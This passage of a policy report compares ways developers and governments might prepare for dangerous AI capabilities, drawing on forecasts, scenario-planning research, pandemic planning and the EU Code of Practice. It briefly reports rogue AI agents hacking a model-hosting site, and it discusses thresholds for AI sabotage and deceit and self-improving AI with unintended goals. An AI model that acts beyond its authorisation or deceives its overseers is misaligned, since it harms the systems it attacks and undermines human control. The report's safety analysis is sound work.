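The grades come from Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They judged that most of the scenario's descriptive predictions were on schedule, even though the measurable ones lagged. The 65 percent figure depends partly on their choice to average categories. Averaging individual predictions gave 75 percent, but they consider this a worse indicator. At 65 percent of the original pace, the scenario's leap from automated coding to superintelligence would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029, without accounting for slower growth in computing power and staff.

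The forecasts concern different milestones, so the rows don't form a single series. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) defines an automated coder as an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. A superhuman AI researcher is a more advanced milestone, reached when a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human team without AI.

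In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, had barely changed their forecasts and felt somewhat more confident in them. Then METR published its study of Anthropic. On November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated from METR's figures that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the scenario in *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4 percent. All the forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down, and they see a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

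Although events with a 4 percent chance happen about one time in 25, the forecasters themselves think their model was wrong. They have not yet settled on why. Their new forecast also relies heavily on METR's estimate, and METR would not have been surprised by a pace well below double.

An organisation that had planned around a single date could have relaxed in February and panicked in November. One that had tested its plan against both slow and fast progress would have had less to change. It could treat the update as a signpost, give more weight to the fast scenario, and start the measures it had reserved for that case. The forecast deserves credit for including numbers that could be proved wrong, because planners can use a forecast as a signpost only if they can tell when it is failing.

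### The case for resilience

On the same day as that forecast, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a research organisation with a different priority. They call resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, the most neglected defence against AI risks and want it to become central. They hold this view while expecting AI's abilities to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available.

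That availability is important to their case because if many people can obtain a dangerous ability, one company's filters and one government's controls will protect less and less. Outbreak detection and faster software repairs don't depend on knowing which model an attacker used or whether it crossed a threshold. A government can start on them before people agree on how fast AI is advancing, and they will still help against natural epidemics and ordinary criminals if the danger from AI turns out to be small.

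In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet. If they are right that organisations adapt slowly to AI, there is time to reform institutions and build defences. In later work, Kapoor and colleagues still take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, and plan to test for it regularly. In their first tests, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that AI agents produced. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between tasks with easily checked answers, where AI has improved rapidly, and open-ended tasks.

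Lifland and colleagues draw nearly the opposite conclusion. They think companies are not on track to make a superhuman AI researcher safe, and that China could probably steal the method for training one, so they consider it urgent to pause or substantially slow frontier development. Defences that take five years to build would help little if the danger arrived in one year. Better hospitals and software might also do little about an AI system that was improving itself inside a company and had goals its developers didn't intend.

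In the illustrative table, the two groups would disagree mainly about how much damage remains after fast progress despite broad defences. At the table's value of 90, broad defences were the choice with the least regret. Lifland and colleagues would probably put the figure far above 130, the point at which the crash programme becomes the better choice, and would add a row for a pause.

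## Evidence from experiments, companies and pandemic planning

Scenario planners claim that people make better decisions after considering several futures, but researchers have rarely tested this. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) found only three earlier experiments on whether scenarios affect managers' judgement, and all three used students. Companies often keep their strategies secret, which makes field research hard. A decision with a 30-year horizon can also turn out well or badly for reasons unrelated to how it was made.

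### Scenarios can raise or lower confidence

When people give a range that should contain the right answer nine times out of ten, the range is usually too narrow. In 1993 Paul Schoemaker reported experiments on whether using scenarios corrects this. MBA students picked a strategic issue, forecast quantities such as a firm's market share, and put a range around each forecast. Their ranges were wider after they worked with scenarios, which should help anyone who starts out overconfident. But Schoemaker had no control group, so he couldn't rule out that the students widened their ranges just because they had spent longer on the question or had guessed what the exercise was supposed to teach them.

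A 1996 study by Kuhn and Sniezek did use a control group and got the opposite result. Psychology undergraduates made forecasts covering five decades, on topics such as the world's population and Chicago's murder rate. Those who used one or more scenarios became more confident than those who used none. The control group makes this better evidence that scenarios affect confidence, although these students were less familiar with their topics than Schoemaker's were.

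Confidence may rise because detail makes a scenario seem more likely than it is. If a scenario has five steps and each has a 70 percent chance of following from the last, the whole scenario has only about a 17 percent chance of happening. A reader who finds each step reasonable can easily overlook this.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who spent two decades scoring experts' political forecasts, described a related problem in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He had specialists imagine different ways a country's future might unfold, such as ways Canada could break up or stay together. This inflated their probability estimates. Their figures for mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than 100 percent, so some had to be too high whatever happened later. For example, an expert might put the chance of a break-up at 20 percent, then imagine three routes to it and give them 10, 12 and 8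 percent, for a total of 30. The most open-minded experts, who were generally the better forecasters, were more prone to the error because they found more of the scenarios believable.

This is strong evidence that scenarios can distort probabilities, but weaker evidence that they lead to bad plans. The health agency described earlier can prepare for a stolen model without deciding how likely the theft is. The distortion matters more when people use a scenario as a forecast, as many readers do with *AI 2027*. Schoemaker thought the distortion could be useful, because a vivid story may offset a planner's overconfidence in business as usual. However, the two errors may not be the same size.

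Training may reduce the problem. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen, Tetlock and colleagues, 2016) reports on a four-year forecasting tournament sponsored by the US intelligence community, in which less than an hour of training made forecasts 6 to 11 percent more accurate than those of a control group. An earlier version of the training taught people to imagine more futures while keeping their probabilities from adding up to more than 100 percent. Unlike most research on scenarios, the tournament compared judgements with what happened, but it tested forecasts of political events, not long-range plans.

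People may also fail to imagine futures that are extreme enough. Scenario planners usually ask for "plausible" outcomes because they expect this to encourage wider thinking than asking for "probable" ones. In *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025) tested this during the coronavirus pandemic with questions about further waves of infection and the British housing market. People gave similar values whether they were asked for plausible or probable extremes, but those asked for "surprising" extremes gave more extreme values. Because only the wording differed, the experiment supports the claim that the wording caused the difference, but it cannot show that the more extreme answers were more useful for planning.

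Scenarios can also make decisions worse. In an experiment on production planning, people who received best-case and worst-case scenarios along with past sales made less accurate forecasts and chose worse production levels than people who saw only past sales. They seemed to focus on whichever scenario matched the latest sales figure and discount the other.

### Transport experts and their investments

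In *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions*, Phadnis, Caplice and Sheffi (2016) studied how scenarios affect people who make such decisions for a living. They ran three one-day workshops for US transport agencies, where company executives, government planners and other specialists judged real proposals for roads, railways and ports over the next 30 years. According to the paper, the agencies intended to use the results in their own plans.

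Each expert judged the investments a few days before the workshop, again after spending the morning on one scenario, and a third time after hearing how the investments fared in all the scenarios. Many experts changed their minds, but overall they became neither more nor less confident. At the second workshop, at an ocean port, 198 of 285 judgements changed between the first and last rounds, while average confidence rose only from 81.1 to 81.4 percent.

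Studying a single scenario pushed experts towards favouring investments that looked useful in it. When experts changed their view of such an investment, the new view was more favourable 63 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent for all changed judgements. Experts who had been certain of a judgement changed it about half as often as others did.

At the third workshop, 27 experts chose how to invest in 13 types of infrastructure, which gave 351 choices before the scenarios and 351 after.

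| Way of investing | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Commit to specific projects (least flexible) | 65% | 50% |
| Second option | 15% | 15% |
| Third option | 12% | 23% |
| Set money aside for that type of infrastructure (most flexible) | 7% | 11% |

This is what scenario planners hope for, because flexible plans are easier to change when a signpost appears. But the workshops had no control group, since the agencies wanted every expert's advice. The participants also spent a day talking to well-informed colleagues, which could have changed their minds even without the scenarios. The evidence for the effect of a single scenario is somewhat better, because the researchers assigned experts to scenarios at random. Even there, the same experts whose judgements the researchers were tracking also voted to decide which investments were useful.

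The 351 choices are also weaker evidence than 351 independent choices would be, because each expert made 13 of them, and someone who likes flexibility will probably choose it repeatedly. The last questionnaire came at the end of the workshop, so it couldn't show whether the effect lasted more than a few weeks. Nobody will know for decades which investments were wise, so we can't yet tell whether the changes in the experts' judgements were improvements.

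### Companies that prepared

If foresight improves decisions, companies that practise it should eventually do better. Rohrbeck and Kum (2018), in *Corporate foresight and its impact on firm performance*, surveyed managers at large European companies in 2008 and compared their answers with the companies' results in 2015. Of 467 firms invited, 135 took part and 83 gave usable answers. They found later profit figures for 70 of these firms and the change in market value for 42.

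They compared how much foresight each firm practised with how much it needed, which they judged by how complex and changeable its business environment was. The two matched in 36 percent of firms, which they called "vigilant". Another 16 percent practised more foresight than they needed, and 48 percent practised less.

Of the firms with the highest profitability in their industries in 2015, 63 percent had been vigilant in 2008, compared with 24 percent of those with the lowest. Vigilant firms averaged 16 percent profitability, against 12 percent for their industries. Their market value had grown by 75 percent, compared with 25 percent across the sample. Firms that did more foresight than they needed lost 6 percent of their value.

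Rohrbeck and Kum found that 40 percent of vigilant firms improved their position, compared with 9 percent of the others. Earlier success is unlikely to explain this, even though successful companies can afford planning departments, because the most profitable firms in 2008 had been less well prepared than the least profitable ones. But if vigilant firms started lower, they had more room to rise, and firms at the bottom of a ranking often move up when their bad luck ends. That could explain part of the difference.

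The numbers are also small. Rohrbeck and Kum list ten vigilant firms, 63 percent of the top performers, so that group must have contained about sixteen firms. If three of the ten had been classified differently, the share would have fallen to 44 percent. The researchers treated any difference above 15 percent as significant, instead of using a statistical test that accounts for sample size. They also did not control for research spending or ownership, and suggest that future studies should.

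Most of the survey questions covered matters other than scenarios, such as how widely a company looked for new technology, how freely its staff shared information, and whether foresight was linked to research and marketing. Even a much larger study with the same result would therefore be stronger evidence for being alert to change in general than for writing scenarios.

### The 2009 dispute over the word "pandemic"

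Pandemic planning also provides evidence, because governments relied on both thresholds and scenarios and then faced real outbreaks. In 2009 the World Health Organization (WHO) used a six-phase scale to tell governments when to step up preparations for a new influenza virus. As Fox News explained, the upper phases measured how far a virus had spread, not how severe it was. Phase 5 required sustained outbreaks in two countries in one WHO region, and phase 6, a full pandemic, required outbreaks in a second region as well.

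That spring a new H1N1 virus, soon known as swine flu, appeared in Mexico. According to WHO's *H1N1 IHR Emergency Committee*, the director-general declared an international emergency on April 25. The first reports were alarming. In one cited by *The swine flu vaccine, public attitudes, and researcher interpretations*, 6.5 percent of hospital patients became critically ill and 41 percent of those died, or almost 3 percent of everyone admitted. By June, WHO considered the disease about as severe as seasonal flu, although healthy young people seemed to suffer more than usual.

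The virus was therefore about to meet the formal test for a pandemic without causing the mass deaths many people associated with the word. In May, Britain, Japan and other governments urged WHO to consider severity before moving to phase 6. The decision had become expensive, partly because several European governments had signed vaccine contracts that would take effect at phase 6. Like the AGI clause in Microsoft's contract, these agreements made large payments depend on a label that someone else had to apply.

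Medical Xpress' *WHO consults emergency flu committee* (2009) reported that WHO's advisers met on June 5 to discuss the flu's severity, while the alert stood at phase 5. They broadly agreed that future announcements should include information about severity, according to a WHO statement reproduced in *Third Meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2009). Six days later the director-general, Margaret Chan, raised the alert to phase 6. *Communicating uncertainty*, a study of Australian television coverage, quotes her as saying that the world was "now at the start of the 2009 influenza pandemic".

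Until early May, a WHO web page described an influenza pandemic as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illness". WHO then removed the phrase, and critics soon noticed. The Council of Europe later cited the removal as evidence that WHO had changed the definition so that it could declare a pandemic without showing that the disease was severe. WHO replied, correctly, that severity had never been part of its formal criteria, but anyone who had relied on the web page had good reason to expect something much deadlier. People's Health Movement's *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* describes a further allegation that WHO had overreacted because of advocacy by vaccine manufacturers.

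An outside committee investigated, and its interviewees included vaccine makers, the editor of the *British Medical Journal* and Paul Flynn, the British politician who had led the Council of Europe's inquiry. In its report, WHO's *Strengthening Response to Pandemics and Other Public-Health Emergencies* (2011), the committee found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced WHO's decisions. But it criticised WHO for changing its online definitions without explanation, lacking a consistent way to describe severity, and making the phases needlessly complicated. It recommended simpler phases and better measures of severity. The committee's chair, Harvey Fineberg, wrote that the world had been lucky and was not ready for a severe pandemic.

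Adding severity to the threshold would not have ended the argument, because WHO would have needed an estimate of severity in June 2009, and nobody could measure it that early. By February 2010, laboratories had confirmed about 16,000 deaths. *Preliminary Estimates of Mortality and Years of Life Lost* warned that this was only the "tip of the iceberg", since most people who die of influenza are never tested. In 2012 a team led by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated that 151,700 to 575,400 people had died in the first year, most of them under 65. The lower figure is more than nine times the confirmed count.

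The choice of definition also affects forecasts. *The effect of the definition of ‘pandemic’ on quantitative assessments* notes that mathematicians have no natural definition of a pandemic, as they do of an epidemic, and examines how the definition used affects estimates of the risk early in an outbreak. Researchers who agree on every fact about a virus can therefore give different odds of a pandemic, just as experts can agree on the facts about an AI model but disagree about whether it is AGI.

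### How WHO dropped its phases and added a new threshold

WHO's member states urged one another to support the committee's 15 recommendations, according to WHO's *Role of the IHR in the H1N1 Outbreak and Response*. In 2013 WHO replaced the six phases with a continuum running from normal conditions through alert and pandemic to recovery. The stages still describe the global situation, but they no longer come with set actions for governments. Each country is supposed to assess its own risk and respond accordingly. *Is England facing an opioid epidemic?*, an article about how definitions affect public health, calls this a "case-by-case approach".

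The change solved the problem of 2009, because a country with few cases no longer had to justify ignoring a global phase. It also made waiting easier for governments. WHO kept one formal alert, the declaration of an international emergency, and issued it for the new coronavirus on January 30, 2020, when it knew of fewer than 100 cases outside China. Many governments did little over the next few weeks, and an independent panel appointed by WHO's director-general later called February 2020 a lost month.

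On March 11, WHO described the outbreak as a pandemic. The word had no legal effect, but many governments introduced strict measures within days. The timing is weak evidence that the world needed a louder alarm than the one WHO had used in January, though some people drew that conclusion. Hospitals in northern Italy were overflowing by March, which would have alarmed governments whatever WHO called the outbreak.

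In June 2024, WHO's members nevertheless restored a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", by amending the International Health Regulations, the treaty that governs these alerts. A pandemic emergency covers an infectious disease that already qualifies as an international emergency and meets four more conditions. The disease must be spreading widely in several countries, exceeding what their health systems can handle, and causing substantial social or economic disruption. For each of these three conditions, a high risk is enough. The disease must also require faster and better coordinated international action. The amendments took effect in September 2025 for most countries, but the United States rejected them.

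This definition corrects two faults of the old phase 6. It takes severity into account, through the effect on health systems, so a mild virus that spreads everywhere should not qualify. It also requires only a high risk, so the director-general can act before hospitals are full. However, as with Anthropic's November determination, outsiders cannot easily check a forecast.

If a planned sharing system takes effect, manufacturers and the countries that host them will also have a financial interest in when WHO declares the new level, a pandemic emergency. Under the pandemic agreement that WHO's members adopted in May 2025, participating manufacturers would make about a fifth of their vaccines, treatments and tests available to WHO during such an emergency, at least half of that as a donation. The members left the details to an annex that they still had to negotiate.

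### Exercises that found the problems in advance

Governments also tested their plans against imagined pandemics. In October 2016, about 950 people from British government departments, local services and other bodies took part in Exercise Cygnus. For three days they responded to a fictional influenza outbreak in its seventh week, which had infected up to half the population and could cause 200,000 to 400,000 deaths.

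Public Health England, which ran the Cygnus exercise, concluded that Britain's plans and resources were not sufficient for a severe pandemic. Participants struggled to find enough social care places for patients leaving hospital, and organisations did not always understand one another's plans. The agency drew 22 detailed lessons.

Britain had completed only eight of the 22 when the coronavirus arrived more than three years later. Officials had paused some of the pandemic work and moved people and money to preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal. That may have been defensible at the time, since the departure, unlike the pandemic, had a date. But nobody had to defend it in public, because the government did not publish the report until October 2020, months after a newspaper obtained it.

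Some of the work proved useful. After Cygnus, officials drafted emergency legislation for an influenza pandemic, which the government used as a basis for the Coronavirus Act in March 2020. Drafting a bill was a defined task that a few lawyers could finish cheaply, whereas expanding social care would have needed several departments, local councils and a great deal of money.

The US health department ran a similar series of exercises, Crimson Contagion, between January and August 2019. In its scenario, tourists returning from China carried a new influenza virus that made 110 million Americans ill and killed 586,000. Federal agencies, 12 states and many hospitals took part.

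According to *The New York Times*, which revealed a draft report in March 2020, participants were unsure which federal agency was in charge, and states had trouble getting equipment. The draft also warned that the country could not quickly make enough masks, medicines and other supplies. All of these problems recurred within months. The Americans had much less time to act than the British, since the draft was dated October 2019 and the coronavirus appeared in China that December. No government could have rebuilt its medical supply chains in that time. The exercise is therefore stronger evidence that scenarios can find weaknesses than that officials ignored the results.

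South Korea did better after combining exercises with legal changes. After an outbreak of another coronavirus, MERS, killed 38 people there in 2015, the country changed its laws so that regulators could approve new tests quickly in an emergency. In December 2019, its disease control agency rehearsed its response to an unknown coronavirus in a family returning from China. The agency could act on what it learned because it already had the power to do so, and the country was testing widely within weeks of its first COVID-19 case. Nobody can separate the effect of the exercise from that of the MERS outbreak, which had given officials and voters a strong reason to prepare.

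### The UK Inquiry and planning around influenza

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's first report, *The resilience and preparedness of the United Kingdom*, published in July 2024, found that the country had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". The government's 2011 strategy was for influenza. The government assumed that nobody could stop a pandemic virus from spreading, so it planned mainly to treat the sick and manage the deaths. Officials had done little to prepare for mass testing, contact tracing or closing much of the economy.

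Part of the problem was that officials planned for each danger around a "reasonable worst-case scenario". The scenario for pandemic influenza involved as many as 820,000 deaths. The scenario for other new infectious diseases, in the 2017 National Risk Register, involved several thousand people with symptoms and up to 100 deaths. Covid-19 killed more than 200,000 people in Britain. Officials had not seriously planned for a new disease other than influenza that could kill on that scale.

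Derbyshire and colleagues' experiment suggests one reason, since the word "reasonable" seems likely to encourage the same caution as "plausible" did. By 2017, SARS and MERS, the most recent new coronaviruses, had caused few cases in Britain, so a small outbreak looked reasonable. Officials might have given a larger number if they had been asked for a surprising outbreak.

A government can run a scenario exercise well and still plan for a single future. In February 2016, eight months before Cygnus, British officials held Exercise Alice, which was about a MERS outbreak. It raised questions about protective equipment and about tracing and isolating exposed people, all of which became urgent in 2020. After the exercise, the government still kept influenza at the centre of its planning.

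The Inquiry recommended that officials assess a wider range of scenarios instead of relying on a single worst case. It also called for a national pandemic exercise at least every three years, with the findings published within three months and an action plan within six. Ministers would have to say publicly which findings they did not intend to act on, though these deadlines would not force a government to spend money. An independent body would check how well prepared the country was.

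Outside assessments of preparedness had not revealed the problem. In October 2019, the Global Health Security Index ranked the United States first and Britain second. Like the studies that grade AI companies' safety frameworks, the index relied heavily on published information, which shows more about a country's plans than about how well its government will carry them out.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

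The dispute of 2009 probably understates how hard it is to apply a threshold to AI. Laboratories around the world could identify the H1N1 virus in a sample, so everyone could agree on how many countries it had reached. Governments argued about what the spread meant and what it should oblige them to do. AI developers face the same arguments without an equivalent test. They also have no record of past AI catastrophes, whereas health planners could study influenza pandemics from 1918, 1957 and 1968. (That record did not help much with a coronavirus.)

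The decision-makers also have different interests. An AI company judges its own product, while WHO did not make or sell the virus, though critics accused it of being influenced by companies that stood to profit from a declaration. The pressure on WHO came from governments that would have to pay for the response. They could lobby for a different test but could not rewrite it alone, whereas Anthropic can change its own threshold.

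But a threshold could achieve more for AI than for influenza. By the time WHO could declare phase 6, the virus was already spreading in several countries, so a declaration could only help people respond. A developer can test a model before releasing it and withhold it if the results are alarming. This advantage disappears once anyone can download a model with the same ability. A government is then in much the same position as a health agency facing a new virus, except that the danger may not pass. WHO ended the H1N1 emergency on August 10, 2010, less than sixteen months after declaring it, but people can keep and copy a downloaded model indefinitely.

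## How each approach handles gradual and uneven growth

A developer can test a model before releasing it, but how much warning the tests give depends on how AI's abilities grow. AI gets better at some tasks much sooner than at others, and the overall pace can change within months. This makes it harder to estimate when each danger will arrive than if all abilities improved together at a steady pace.

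### A steady average that hides large differences

Progress averaged over many tests has been surprisingly regular. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its Capabilities Index has risen at a steady rate of 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

Progress in individual subjects is less regular. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 for mathematics but scored 164 for software engineering, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). If the two scales are comparable, Astra's six-point gap equals about five months of progress at 14 points a year. AI hacking ability has also advanced quickly. OpenAI placed Astra at its Critical level for cybersecurity, and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports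 that rogue OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

AI is weaker at open-ended work. The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI can complete whole freelance projects, such as architectural designs, animations and web applications. Import AI (2026) reports that the best success rate rose from 2.5 percent in October 2025 to 16.1 percent in July 2026. Success on these projects follows average capability, as measured by Epoch's index, only loosely. GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher than Claude Opus 4.8 on Epoch's index but completed 6.3 percent of the projects, compared with 8.3 percent for Opus. Claude Fable 5, which achieved the 16.1 percent rate, completed two and a half times as many projects as GPT-5.5, although it was only about four points ahead on Epoch's index, or three months of progress at the usual rate.

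In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) also gave models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research, and held them to the standards for human work. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65 percent. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard for an employee, including the two with the best index scores.

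One organisation's tasks can't represent all office work, and these weaknesses may not last, since the freelance scores are rising fast. But some unevenness may persist because developers can most easily train and test models on tasks that a computer can grade. Epoch AI found that progress sped up in 2024, but similarly cautions that it may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

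Unevenness also makes it harder to say whether AGI has arrived. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (November 9, 2026), Mollick called Anthropic's newest model "almost" AGI. Even though his definition covers only intellectual tasks done on a computer, he found that the model fell well behind people on important parts of many tasks. He adds that its failures are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors.

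### Four designs on three paths

Suppose a developer needs 20 months to build its safeguards, and AI could follow one of three hypothetical paths. On the smooth path, AI becomes dangerous at hacking, dangerous in biology and able to do most office work after 36 months. On the uneven path, it becomes dangerous at hacking after 12 months and in biology after 24, but can't do most office work until month 72. The accelerating path matches the smooth one for the first 12 months, then progress doubles in speed, so AI reaches all three capabilities at month 24.

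The developer could choose one of four designs:

- It acts when AI reaches AGI, which here means doing most office work.
- It sets a threshold for each danger, with a buffer worth ten months of ordinary progress.
- It forecasts the dangers every six months, starting now, and begins work when one looks 20 months away or less.
- It plans for all three futures, starts now on safeguards that are useful in each, and saves the rest for when signposts appear.

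The table shows how much warning each design gives before the first dangerous ability arrives.

| Design | Smooth growth | Uneven growth | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI trigger | None | None (60 months late) | None |
| Separate thresholds with buffers | 10 months | 10 months | 5 months |
| Reviews at fixed dates | 18 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| Scenario plan with signposts | 36 months | 12 months | 24 months |

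The AGI trigger does worst on the uneven path, where it takes effect five years after AI becomes dangerous at hacking. Separate thresholds work well when growth is uneven because each danger has its own warning, provided the developer anticipated it.

Acceleration on this path reduces the warning from fixed reviews the most, by two-thirds, compared with half for thresholds. At month 12, the reviewers still expect the danger to be 24 months away. When they meet again at month 18, they find that they have 6 months left instead of 18.

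The scenario plan looks best partly because the example assumes it is funded from the first month. It also gives an early start only to safeguards that are useful in every future. If the developer waits for a signpost before starting work on a safeguard, it has only the time left after the signpost appears.

That time can be short. The public health agency described earlier was watching for a downloadable model as capable as the first commercial models to have stricter filters. On Epoch AI's index, Claude Opus 4, one of those commercial models, scored 143.0 on its release in May 2025, and a downloadable model from the Chinese company Alibaba scored 144.8 two months later. An agency that relied on this index would have started its review that July. The index doesn't measure how much a model can help with weapons, so the agency would still have needed to test the model's abilities in biology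 before spending much money.

### How long a buffer lasts

The ten-month buffer in the example comes from Anthropic's 2023 policy, under which effective compute would have to grow sixfold to get from the warning level to the dangerous one. If effective compute grows by a factor of *g* each year, a *B*-fold buffer lasts log *B* ÷ log *g* years.

At the ninefold yearly growth in Anthropic's current example, a sixfold buffer would last log 6 ÷ log 9 = 0.82 years, or about ten months. At double that pace, or 81-fold growth per year, it would last about five months. By comparison, about 20 months passed between Anthropic's first policy in September 2023 and its first use of the stricter safeguards in May 2025.

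| | 9-fold growth a year | 81-fold growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| Time that a sixfold buffer lasts | 9.8 months | 4.9 months |
| Time left if three months pass before the next test | 6.8 months | 1.9 months |
| Time left if six months pass before the next test | 3.8 months | None |
| Buffer needed for 20 months of warning | 39-fold | About 1,500-fold |

These figures are only an illustration. Anthropic gave the ninefold growth as a hypothetical. The calculation treats growth as continuous, although developers train models in large separate steps, and it assumes that dangerous abilities depend only on effective compute. The 20 months that passed may also differ from the time the work needed, because Anthropic was already preparing the safeguards when it published the policy and might have finished them sooner if a model had required them.

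Anthropic meant the buffer only to let training continue safely while staff ran the tests. If the safeguards still weren't ready, the company would pause, and it promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to. Anthropic dropped the promise to pause in 2026, so warnings now have to come early enough for the company to finish its safeguards without a pause.

The middle rows of the table show why the gap between tests matters. A model might reach the warning level the day after a test, and nobody would notice until the next one. With tests every three months, doubling the pace cuts the remaining time by almost three-quarters, from 6.8 months to 1.9. With tests every six months, a model at the faster pace could become dangerous about a month before its next test.

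The 2023 policy's partial remedy was to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute as well as every three months. A fourfold increase takes nearly eight months at the ordinary pace and less than four at double that pace. Tests tied to growth therefore come sooner when progress speeds up, unlike tests tied to the calendar. But the developer has to be able to measure that growth, and improvements made after training can be hard to count.

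### Dangers that no single threshold catches

Separate thresholds can also miss a serious danger that comes from several moderate abilities combined. Suppose someone attacking a power company must find a flaw, write software to exploit it, trick an employee and avoid detection. A developer sets a threshold of 80 percent success for each of these four stages.

One model succeeds 90 percent of the time at finding flaws but only 10 percent of the time at each of the attack's other three stages. It crosses a threshold, yet its chance of completing the attack is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or about 0.1 percent. A second model crosses no threshold but succeeds 70 percent of the time at every stage, so its chance of completing the attack is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24 percent.

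This assumes that the stages are independent and that the model works alone. If an expert hacker did the last three stages, the first model would be the more useful assistant. Separate thresholds therefore work better for dangers where AI supplies one missing skill than for those where it does the whole job.

Greater access can also make a model dangerous, even if its abilities stay the same. Anthropic's sabotage threshold accounts for this by including models with only a "moderate" capacity for independent action and deceit, if people also rely on them heavily and give them extensive access to sensitive systems. An existing model could therefore cross the threshold just because Anthropic connected it to more of its own computers.

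The Frontier Model Forum describes another way to catch combinations, which Meta has used. The developer starts with an outcome it considers intolerable, such as a particular kind of attack, and lists the ways someone could use AI to cause it. It then tests whether a model would make any of those routes possible. This brings some of the method of scenario planning into a safety framework, but as with any set of scenarios, the developer can only test the routes it has imagined.

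### The designs compared

The four tests from the start of the report can now be applied to each design.

| Design | Lead time | Missed and false alarms | Disputes | Binding power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI trigger | Poor, because dangerous abilities can arrive long before general ones | Misses narrow dangers; gives a false alarm if AI becomes general without becoming more dangerous | Severe, because definitions differ and everything depends on one decision | Strong in a contract, until the parties renegotiate |
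| Separate thresholds with buffers | Moderate, but shrinks as progress speeds up | Catches listed dangers; misses combinations; wide buffers cause false alarms | Common when results are close to the threshold | Strong if the safeguard is affordable or a law requires it; weak if the company can rewrite the rule |
| Reviews at fixed dates | Depends on the interval and the forecasts | Can find unexpected dangers, but misses changes between reviews | Few about when to review, more about the conclusions | Strong on holding the review, weak on acting afterwards |
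| Scenario plan with signposts | Longest, if someone funds early work | Can cover combinations; misses futures that nobody imagined; some preparation goes unused | Few, because everyone expects revisions | Weak, unless someone attaches duties to the signposts |

No design does well on every test. Lead time and binding power are especially hard to combine, because early evidence is usually too weak to justify an expensive requirement.

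### What the EU Code combines

The European Union's code of practice combines tiers, forecasts, scenarios and regular reviews. *AI Act Documents*, by the independent experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter, describes the code as a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act. Developers that don't sign it must show another way that they meet the law's requirements.

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires each developer to outline the safeguards that each of its capability tiers would need. The developer must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have already reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a set of probabilities, but the developer must explain its assumptions.

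This forecast can show that a developer may not have enough time to prepare, which the tiers alone would not show. Suppose a developer sees a 40 percent chance that its model will reach the next hacking tier within a year, and the security for that tier takes a year to build. Even if the developer starts building today, there is a 40 percent chance that the model will reach the tier before the security is ready. The developer could then start at once, plan a delay or look for a faster safeguard. A company with only a threshold might not do this calculation until a model was close to crossing the threshold.

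The Code also requires scenarios for each risk, but lets the developer decide how many to write and how detailed to make them. These scenarios mainly describe how a model could cause harm, and the developer uses them to estimate how likely and severe that harm would be. Unlike Shell's scenarios, they don't describe alternative futures, and a developer could meet the requirement without asking whether its plan would still work if progress were faster.

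Another requirement is closer to a signpost. Before releasing a model, the developer must give the European Commission's AI Office its reasons for considering the risk acceptable and list the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold. If one of these conditions occurs, the developer has to update its report. For example, a developer might argue that its model is safe because outsiders can't get around its filters. If someone then published a way to get around them, the developer would have to do a new assessment.

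The reviews combine fixed dates with events.

| Review | When it happens |
|---|---|
| Quick tests during a model's life | At points the developer sets in advance, such as a date, an amount of training or wider access for users |
| Full risk assessment | Before release, and when the earlier reasoning no longer holds |
| Report on the developer's most capable models | At least every six months, with some exceptions |
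| Review of the whole framework | Every 12 months, or sooner if the framework may have become inadequate |

The 12-month review has to consider how the developer expects to build and use models over the next year. If AI progress were twice as fast as usual, that year would contain two years' worth of progress, so the event-based reviews would matter more.

The consequences are stronger than those in Anthropic's current policy. A developer may proceed with a model only if it determines that the risks are acceptable with a safety margin. The margin must allow for improvements after testing, tests that failed to draw out the model's full ability, and safeguards that people get around. If the risks are unacceptable, or soon will be, the developer must fix the problem before continuing, and may have to restrict or withdraw the model. The developer must judge the overall risk as well as each separate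 risk, which gives it a reason to look for dangerous combinations.

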